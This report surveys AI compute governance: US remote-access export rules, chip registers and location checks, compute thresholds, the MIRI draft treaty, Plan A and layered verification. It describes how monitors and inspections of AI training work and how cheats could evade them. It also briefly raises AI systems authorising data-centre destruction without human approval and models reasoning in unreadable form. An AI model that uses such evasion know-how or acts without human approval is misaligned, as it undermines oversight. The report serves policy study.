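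### Renting chips in another country

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries and download the weights of the models they train there, without any hardware entering China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified in May that sending chips to a company with its headquarters in China requires a licence even if its data centre is elsewhere. It was much less clear whether export rules covered renting chips owned by a company from a third country.

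The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an attempt to close this gap. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the bureau is still collecting comments on it. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order.

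An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a lot of computing power to companies from China, Macau or the other countries under an American arms embargo, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the limit as a total of 12 million TPP at one data centre or across several that work as a single pool. That is 750 H100s or H200s at 16,000 TPP each.

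This limit severely restricts training but still allows a lot of inference. If 750 H100s ran at 30% of their maximum speed, the rate Huawei's engineers reached with Pangu, they would do about 7 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them 14 years. However, if the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, then after about two and a half years the same chips could train a model of that ability in one year. For inference, 750 H200s could run 46 copies of Kimi K2 at once in vLLM's sixteen-chip arrangement.

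The rule still applies after a chip has been exported. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre that legally imported its chips needs a licence if it later starts providing this much computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Exporters have to find out whether a data centre checks who owns and controls its customers. If the data centre can't or won't tell them, the bureau will presume that the exporter knew about any forbidden use. The licence requirement doesn't cover computing power used only to recommend products or content, as shops and social media companies do.

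The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will divert them. American-owned data centres in those countries are exempt if the supplier reports its shipments. Factories that make and package chips also need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips if the bureau hasn't approved or authorised the designer. This requirement works only while few factories can make such chips and those factories obey American law.

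The legal basis for the remote-access controls is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was outside the export regulations, because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such services, but Congress hasn't passed it. A court could therefore decide that parts of the November rule exceed the bureau's authority.

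### The end of the control on model weights

The November 2026 rule also ended an export control on software. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of licences for advanced chips. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) says the Diffusion Rule also controlled exports of the weights of closed models, which their developers don't publish. This control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the whole Diffusion Rule, and did so through the November 2026 rule. Holland & Knight confirm that this removed the control on weights.

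The United States has therefore tightened its control of hardware while dropping its specific export control on model weights, the most valuable kind of AI software. This is consistent with the argument that chips are the part of AI a government can control. But it is weak evidence that controlling weights doesn't work, because the weight control was part of the Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced and then removed as a whole.

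The government still uses its power over chips to influence what people do with models. Holland & Knight note that the November rule can apply when a data centre's customer isn't Chinese but is training models for a Chinese company or providing models to one. The commitments about weights that come with H200 sales work similarly. Both depend on the customer continuing to need American chips, so someone who already has the weights and can run them on other hardware has much less reason to comply.

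### Registering and inspecting data centres

A register of AI chips would record who owns them and where they are, and inspectors could compare the entries with what they find. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international register and a requirement that cloud companies and developers report how much compute they use for training. Regulators could then notice a cluster large enough for a frontier model before anyone finished training on it.

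No international register exists, but governments are introducing parts of one. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The American exemption for US-owned data centres in the five high-risk countries requires suppliers to send the bureau detailed monthly reports. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes further checks that a government could introduce within about a year.

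Inspections depend more on trained staff and access to the site than on new technology. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, assessed whether different ways of confirming a chip's location were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. One of the researchers told Tavenner that physical inspections met all four criteria, but that three other methods fell short on security: video inspections, inventory software and having owners mail chips in.

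Inspections also rely partly on surprise. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises an American bill for listing "periodic" audits as an acceptable method without requiring them to be random or at short notice, as some nuclear inspections are. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sensible, because a predictable visit gives an owner time to prepare.

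Even a perfect count of chips doesn't show what they are used for, since the same servers can answer customers' questions one week and train a new model the next. Finding out requires honest reports or some way to monitor the work. Sastry and colleagues' proposals include monitoring that protects privacy.

More efficient hardware would make unregistered clusters harder to find. If chips reached the 200-fold improvement in energy efficiency that Ho and colleagues consider possible, the work of 100,000 H100s would need 350 kilowatts instead of 70 megawatts. Methods such as DiLoCo, which spread training across distant sites, also make clusters harder to find, without any change in the chips. Including small sites in the register would reduce this problem, but the register would cost more to run and be more intrusive.

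### Thresholds on training compute

A compute threshold makes a developer's legal duties for a model depend on how many operations were used to train it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

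California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, counting both the original training run and later refinements to the model. No US federal law sets a similar threshold for developers.

Developers can usually estimate a model's training compute before they start, at about six operations per weight for each token. Regulators can compare that estimate with the chips and time available. At 30% of maximum speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 39 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and 100 would take more than ten years. Most small companies and university researchers therefore fall below the threshold and avoid the strictest duties.

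Sara Hooker, who coined the term "hardware lottery", argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that such thresholds will miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. For example, she noted that Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B from 2023. By the six-operations rule, Llama 3 8B took about a fifth as much compute to train. Better data and post-training can both produce such gains.

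DeepSeek-V3 supports her objection. It uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is only a third of the European threshold, although the model was one of the best open-weight models when it came out.

The usual reply is that a threshold is only a first filter. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute is useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, because it is easy to measure and known in advance, but that regulators should use other evidence to decide what precautions a model needs. This is a good answer to the complaint about harmless models, which would only undergo some unnecessary testing, but a weaker answer to the complaint about dangerous ones, because nobody may examine a model that the filter missed.

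The AI Act partly deals with this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its abilities and number of users. A developer can also argue that its model is an exception despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has since published expert papers on the compute threshold and on other ways to classify models, such as by how many people they reach. Hooker also recommended combining compute with other measures of risk and adjusting thresholds as the technology changes.

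A fixed threshold becomes outdated in two ways. As training runs grow, it covers more models that are no longer at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 50 times the European figure. Models below the threshold also become more capable. If the compute needed for an ability falls by two-thirds each year, one that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take less than 4 × 10²³ in 2026. The Commission can change the number, but lowering it to keep up with better algorithms would bring in many more developers. Distillation and heavier use of inference also weaken the threshold, because neither adds much to a model's own training compute.

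### Checking where a chip is

A location check could help show whether an exported chip is still where its buyer said it would be. Satellite navigation isn't suitable because its signals are easy to fake and don't reach well inside data centres, so the main alternative is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies and proves its identity using a secret key built into the processor.

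Suppose the reply arrives 20 milliseconds after the server sent the message. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so in that time they can cover 4,000 kilometres. That includes the journey there and back, so the chip is at most 2,000 kilometres away:

maximum distance = signal speed × reply time ÷ 2

If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be almost anywhere in Southeast Asia but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres a second, so the chip would be within 3,000 kilometres whatever the signal travelled through. A closer server narrows the range. A reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 kilometres if the signal travelled by fibre, or 750 at the speed of light in a vacuum.

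Cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays, which makes a chip seem further away than it is. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is close, but a slow one proves little, because the chip might be in the wrong country or the connection might be poor. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, concludes that the method is much less precise than satellite navigation but harder to fake, and precise enough to help enforce export controls.

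The costs look modest. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, roughly the American price of 5 to 23 servers with B300 chips. The software update for the chips might cost less than $1 million. CSET simulated more than 10 million combinations of assumptions, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than this kind of check in any of them. The researchers still recommend inspections as a supplement, such as to follow up a suspicious result.

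The technology's readiness has been disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, wrote in March 2026 that the proposed tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But researchers had already demonstrated the method on H100s. Congressman Bill Foster, who supports the requirements, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster said its staff never put it in writing.

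Foster's bill, the Chip Security Act, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. The committee's version, which Rehman quotes, would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks, as far as practicable, on whether someone had diverted a chip. The department could choose among location signals, audits and other methods, so every chip wouldn't necessarily have to send a signal.

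The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. On 3 December, the last congressional leader who had to sign off agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, along with two bills that would further restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Eastland notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act has a very good chance of becoming law.

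A location check can't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good reason to combine location checks with rules on remote access, but the checks can still help against smuggling. CSET's researchers expect them mainly to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, though the researchers say nobody can know how much smuggling this would deter.

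The check also depends on chips that can prove their identity. It would not cover Huawei's chips or older hardware without the necessary key. Like every method that catches only some smuggling, it becomes less useful as algorithms improve, because a developer can do more with the chips that investigators miss.

### Restrictions built into chips

More ambitious proposals would make chips block certain kinds of work. Sastry and colleagues discuss limiting how chips connect to each other, so that nobody could combine enough of them for a very large training run. They also consider letting a regulator restrict a chip remotely, or requiring several parties to approve a risky training run before it can start. Such a chip would enforce a rule itself, whereas a licence or an inspection depends on people detecting and responding to violations.

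The United States has already tried a simple limit on the links between chips. Its October 2022 controls covered chips that combined high performance with fast links, so Nvidia gave the H800, its chip for the Chinese market, slower links than the H100. A year later the government stopped using link speed as a criterion and restricted the H800 as well. By then Chinese companies had bought many H800s, and DeepSeek used H800s to train V3. This limit was mild, and a stricter one might have worked better. But the episode suggests that limits on links will become less effective as developers learn to train with less communication between chips.

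Most of the other functions are much less ready. Sastry and colleagues warn that some of their proposals still need fundamental research. A chip has to distinguish forbidden work from permitted work, although both consist largely of the same multiplications, and the restriction has to keep working for years in a machine its owner physically controls. *Transformer* reports that major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years. Even then, companies would still have millions of older chips without the new functions, and those chips would remain useful for years, especially for inference.

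Customers may also refuse to buy restricted chips. When Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's processors in 2025, the company replied that they contain no kill switches or backdoors and that adding either would be a bad idea. Location checks need neither, but Nvidia worries that any such requirement will make foreign buyers trust its products less. Buyers with no alternative would probably accept the restrictions anyway. But as Huawei's chips improve and become easier to get, more buyers will have a choice, and each function Washington adds to American chips will give them another reason to switch.

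## Proposed agreements to limit AI through hardware

One country can't control chips that other countries make, so several groups have drafted agreements between the United States and China. Inspectors could count chips under such an agreement, but they couldn't count the ideas that reduce how many chips a model needs. The two most detailed proposals are a draft treaty from November 2025, which would ban much of the research into such ideas, and Plan A, from July 2026, which would require companies to publish that research. Neither is close to adoption.

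### A draft treaty that bans large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the treaty's full text. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and want to delay superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until people know how to build it safely. They think learning how could take decades.

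The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need none. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could add more than 10²³ FLOP of training to one.

The largest training runs have probably used more than a hundred times as much compute as these limits allow, and even DeepSeek-V3's training would have been illegal. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore chose a level of compute that seems safe with 2025's algorithms and leaves some margin for better ones.

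To enforce the limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to find and register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private ownership, but the owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

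The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. Running 8-bit arithmetic at half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. An unregistered cluster could easily do the smallest runs, but a banned run would be impractically slow. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few hobbyists would be affected. By comparison, the American remote-access rule of November 2026 sets its limit at 750 H100s.

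Small clusters would be the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. For these, the treaty would rely on sales records, reporting laws and whistleblowers, and on each government searching its own territory honestly.

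### Why the treaty also restricts research

Limits on chips and training runs would gradually stop working if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues use the 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen unregistered H100s could then train it in about a week without anyone's approval. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, it would reach 10²² FLOP in two years.

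Progress could also come in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They also worry that a different kind of AI, such as the brain-like AI Byrnes expects, might need far less compute from the start.

The treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on how to train models outside monitored sites, on better AI chips and on better ways to make them. An international body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban, and nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

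Inspectors can't count ideas, so they would monitor researchers instead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work and place auditors in some organisations. Whistleblowers could get asylum abroad. Monitored training runs could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in the training code would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

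These measures would probably expose a company with hundreds of researchers, but they might miss a group of five. Scher and colleagues concede that work on a different kind of AI might take only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. By their own argument, this is some of the most dangerous research. They cite nuclear secrecy as a precedent, but inspectors can look for the enriched uranium or plutonium needed to build a bomb, while a sufficiently efficient AI algorithm might need no unusual materials.

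### Plan A: more chips, published algorithms

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes slowing AI progress rather than stopping it. Its *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group says it is recommending this plan, not predicting it. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, summarises the plan in *Introducing Plan A*.

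The two countries would take joint control of newly made chips, find the existing ones and move them all into data centres that each side could audit. Most AI chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC should help find the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that the search would find 98.5% of existing chips. Alexander says the technology to monitor what the data centres are doing would not be ready for another one to two years.

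The missing 1.5% could still be a lot of computing power. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a reader quoted the group's median estimate that a secret Chinese project could have the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. A co-author of the plan replied that this figure doesn't account for the chance of detection. That many H100s, running at 30% of their maximum speed, could do 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as a recent frontier training run, in under three days. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

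Smuggling gives some reason to doubt that governments could find so many chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Nvidia's customer records won't show where smuggled chips ended up. Chinese officials could help find them, but the plan is supposed to work even if China hides as many chips as it can.

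Once the chips were under control, both countries would let AI improve up to a shared limit. They would raise this limit together until the mid-2030s, when AI would be about as capable as the best human experts, and then pause to work on safety. Most of the improvement would come from adding chips. Companies would have to publish their algorithms, but a joint body would decide which ones were too dangerous to use.

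*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a later post by Alexander, explains that publication is meant to spread power by letting any company with enough compute build a model comparable to the leader's. The plan predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. However, companies could not release the weights of new models after 2030, because a developer can't enforce safeguards on a model that anyone can download.

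The plan would leave existing phones and laptops alone. According to Alexander, it estimates that training one frontier model would require linking together 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could do in secret. If production of consumer devices looked likely to roughly double, governments could cap it with tradable permits, require chips that can't train AI, or do both. Alexander expects production to double by the mid-2030s if AI doesn't cause a boom.

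The estimate of 5% to 10% could become outdated much sooner. If the compute needed to train today's frontier models fell threefold a year, training one would take about 0.2% to 0.4% of today's devices after three years. Limits on the number of devices would not slow this decline, so the plan also has to slow algorithmic progress.

Alexander wants the plan's work finished within a decade or two, partly because once a university's computers could train a dangerous AI, anyone could hide enough hardware to do it. Stopping progress completely might take authoritarian measures. Treaties also tend to break down. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after a suspension in 2023. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with the hidden 1.5% of chips would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems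 do AI research and progress keeps accelerating.

### Whether to publish or restrict research

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wanted governments to limit advanced AI knowledge to people with security clearances and to make leaks a serious crime, as they already do for some military technology. Under this proposal, the United States and China would each keep officials in the other's laboratories at all times.

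Another reader objected that if both governments knew of such an algorithm, each could secretly run it, and neither could be sure that the other wasn't. Publishing the algorithm wouldn't prevent this, but it would warn everyone that limits on large data centres were no longer enough. One of the plan's authors also replied that restricting what researchers can tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, but was open to tighter restrictions if there were political support for them.

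How well such agreements would work depends largely on whether a small group could use what others publish. A third reader estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a commenter argued that sudden improvements that work with little compute have been rare. Gundlach and colleagues' results support both claims for the years up to 2023.

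But a method that works best at large scale would still help a government that had hidden a million chips. Publishing algorithms therefore seems fairly safe if the main threat is a small group with a hundred graphics cards, but much riskier if the main threat is a secret state project.

### What happens to the chips if the deal breaks down

Plan A would also leave the world with far more AI chips than it has now. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that this would be very dangerous if the deal broke down. In the plan's scenario, total compute grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion would then be 25 times faster in 2033 than in 2030, so a year of progress might take two weeks.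 In 2040 it would be about 600 times faster, and a year of progress might take less than a day.

The AI Futures Project now estimates that a tenfold cut in compute would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% chance that the factor is between 3.5 and 8. If the same factor applied to all four tenfold increases, the speed-up by 2040 would be between 150-fold and 4,100-fold. A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that compute can't speed up everything. Researchers have to wait a week for the result of a week-long experiment, however many chips they have. Such delays make a year of progress in a day implausible, but even a tenfold speed-up would leave governments only about five weeks to respond.

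Under the plan, each side could destroy the other's chips. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones would be in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the other country. If China discovered that the United States was cheating, it could stop sending messages and destroy the American data centres.

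Davidson doubts that governments would detect cheating quickly enough, and even more that they would act on it. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would here discourage a country from enforcing the deal, because if it destroyed its rival's data centres, it would probably lose its own. The enforcing country would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheat could quickly rebuild. By the late 2030s, this could mean destroying most of the physical economy in both countries. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could make the decision without human approval, which would make the threat more credible but a false alarm catastrophic.

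### Limiting compute instead of algorithms

Davidson leans towards the opposite approach, which is to stop adding AI chips and let algorithms improve slowly. Less hardware would then be available for a race if the deal failed. Mistakes would also be easier to correct, because governments could allow more chips later but would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres.

One drawback of limiting compute is that AI systems might become harder to check. Developers who lack the compute for large models that reason in readable text might get the same abilities from smaller models that reason in internal numbers, which people can't read.

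Another drawback is that better algorithms can leak. The AI Futures Project replies that algorithms spread to secret projects but chips don't, which is why Plan A lets legal projects get ahead by adding chips. Davidson proposes improving security and favouring algorithms that work only at large scale. He also suggests designing software and chips together, so that the best software runs very inefficiently on other hardware. Making models less portable in this way might delay a secret project, but Chinese companies' success in adapting models to Huawei chips suggests that good engineers could eventually get around it.

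A contributor to Plan A, replying to the AI Futures Project's announcement, also preferred to limit the supply of compute and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years. Gaining that much time would require a large slowdown in algorithmic progress. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about 14-million-fold in 15 years. If they improved by 30% a year, Byrnes's estimate for learning algorithms alone, it would fall only about 51-fold.

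In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithms improve only through experiments that use compute, which supports the contributor's guess. Barnett's study is less encouraging, since about half of the innovations he examined would have been possible with eight H100s. The AI Futures Project accepts that limits on compute would be easier to enforce than Plan A's limits on algorithms, and lists their effect on research as an open question. For now, limiting compute looks like the better choice for enforcement, but nobody knows how long it would work.

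### Whether chip rules lead to a surveillance state

Many critics said Plan A would create a global surveillance state. Alexander answered by listing what it would require. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. Companies that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove they were running the code they claimed. The chips would eventually have software that let either country stop them.

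Alexander compares this with American rules for controlled drugs such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies also have to register and accept inspections, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database. The rules annoy doctors and patients, but most people never notice them, and a month's supply of Xanax still costs $14. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about average to the 95th percentile of American industries for strictness of regulation. He also points out that the January 2026 rule on H200 sales already makes exporters check their customers, and that few people called it dystopian.

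This answer is convincing for expensive data-centre chips but less so for consumer devices. A laptop designed not to train AI restricts what its owner can do with it, and somebody has to decide which calculations count as training. Alexander accepts that the ban on new open-weight models would be a real loss of freedom. He also worries that a government might adopt the ban without the requirement to publish algorithms, which would concentrate power instead of spreading it.

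The draft treaty is much more vulnerable to the objection, because it would let officials question scientists and ban some teaching and publishing. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, and suggest keeping them narrow and sharing control among countries. They also argue that the alternative is worse, because a private company that built superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. This is a strong reply if superintelligence is likely within a few decades, but someone who doubts that will mainly see the treaty's drawbacks.

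Monitoring AI research can also partly replace monitoring chips. If nobody slows algorithmic progress, controls on chips will have to cover smaller and smaller machines to prevent the same abilities. Scher and colleagues would rather monitor thousands of researchers than billions of devices, because they doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

### Whether AI can be limited like weapons

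The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, objected in July 2026 that AI is a general capability, which governments can't count and cap as they do weapons. The institute is right that abilities can't be counted this way, which is why both proposals count chips instead. Scher and colleagues compare their training limits with a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Unlike that cap, a limit on compute needs regular revision, because the same amount of compute can produce more capable AI as algorithms improve.

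Chips also have far more peaceful uses than warheads. Capping their number would prevent a lot of harmless work, so both proposals let people keep using chips under supervision. Inspectors then have to find out what the chips are doing, which is much harder than counting them.

### What layered verification could confirm

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. Suppose a company declares that its cluster trained a translation model. Inspectors would have to confirm that the chips did this work, that the model follows the rules, that the same chips didn't do anything else on a large scale, and that the company has no hidden cluster. A company could cheat by getting past just one of these checks.

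For each check, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers:

| Layer | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which programs, models and data the chips used | Existing versions are probably possible to hack |
| Devices that tap the links between chips | Whether the data passing between chips matches the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
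| Sensors that measure, for example, power use | Whether the declared work accounts for all the cluster's activity | Small violations can hide within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Staff may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Hidden clusters and false declarations | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence |

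Any one layer, if fully implemented, could in principle cover all four checks, so a cheater would have to defeat all six layers. To protect trade secrets, inspectors could run their tests on a small computing cluster that both sides had secured. The cluster would take in a company's weights and data and output little more than a pass or fail.

The sensors would need to be precise. At 30% of their maximum speed, 10,000 H100s do about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days. If inspectors underestimated this total by 13%, a company could hide a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that the draft treaty would allow. With 100,000 H100s, an underestimate of 1.3% would be enough.

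Inspectors could also rerun part of the declared work and compare the results. But rounding can change a model's answers from one GPU to another, so inspectors would first need a reliable way to control for it. Baker and colleagues outline some ways to do this.

Some activities would go largely undetected even if every layer worked. Baker and colleagues designed the system for work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. It might not detect a small team running a stolen model, or a narrow military system that needs little compute. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s is less than a hundredth of the scale this system covers, so enforcing it would depend heavily on police work and informants. Sensors in a data centre also cannot detect a forbidden discovery that nobody has yet run on its chips, although a whistleblower might report it.

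Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start fairly soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. They don't think verification can hold back a particular ability forever, because chips keep getting faster and more numerous while algorithms improve. Its purpose would be to keep the most advanced systems under observation while governments prepare defences. If the defences needed more time, governments could also limit chip production and perhaps experiments that use a lot of compute, though this would have major drawbacks.
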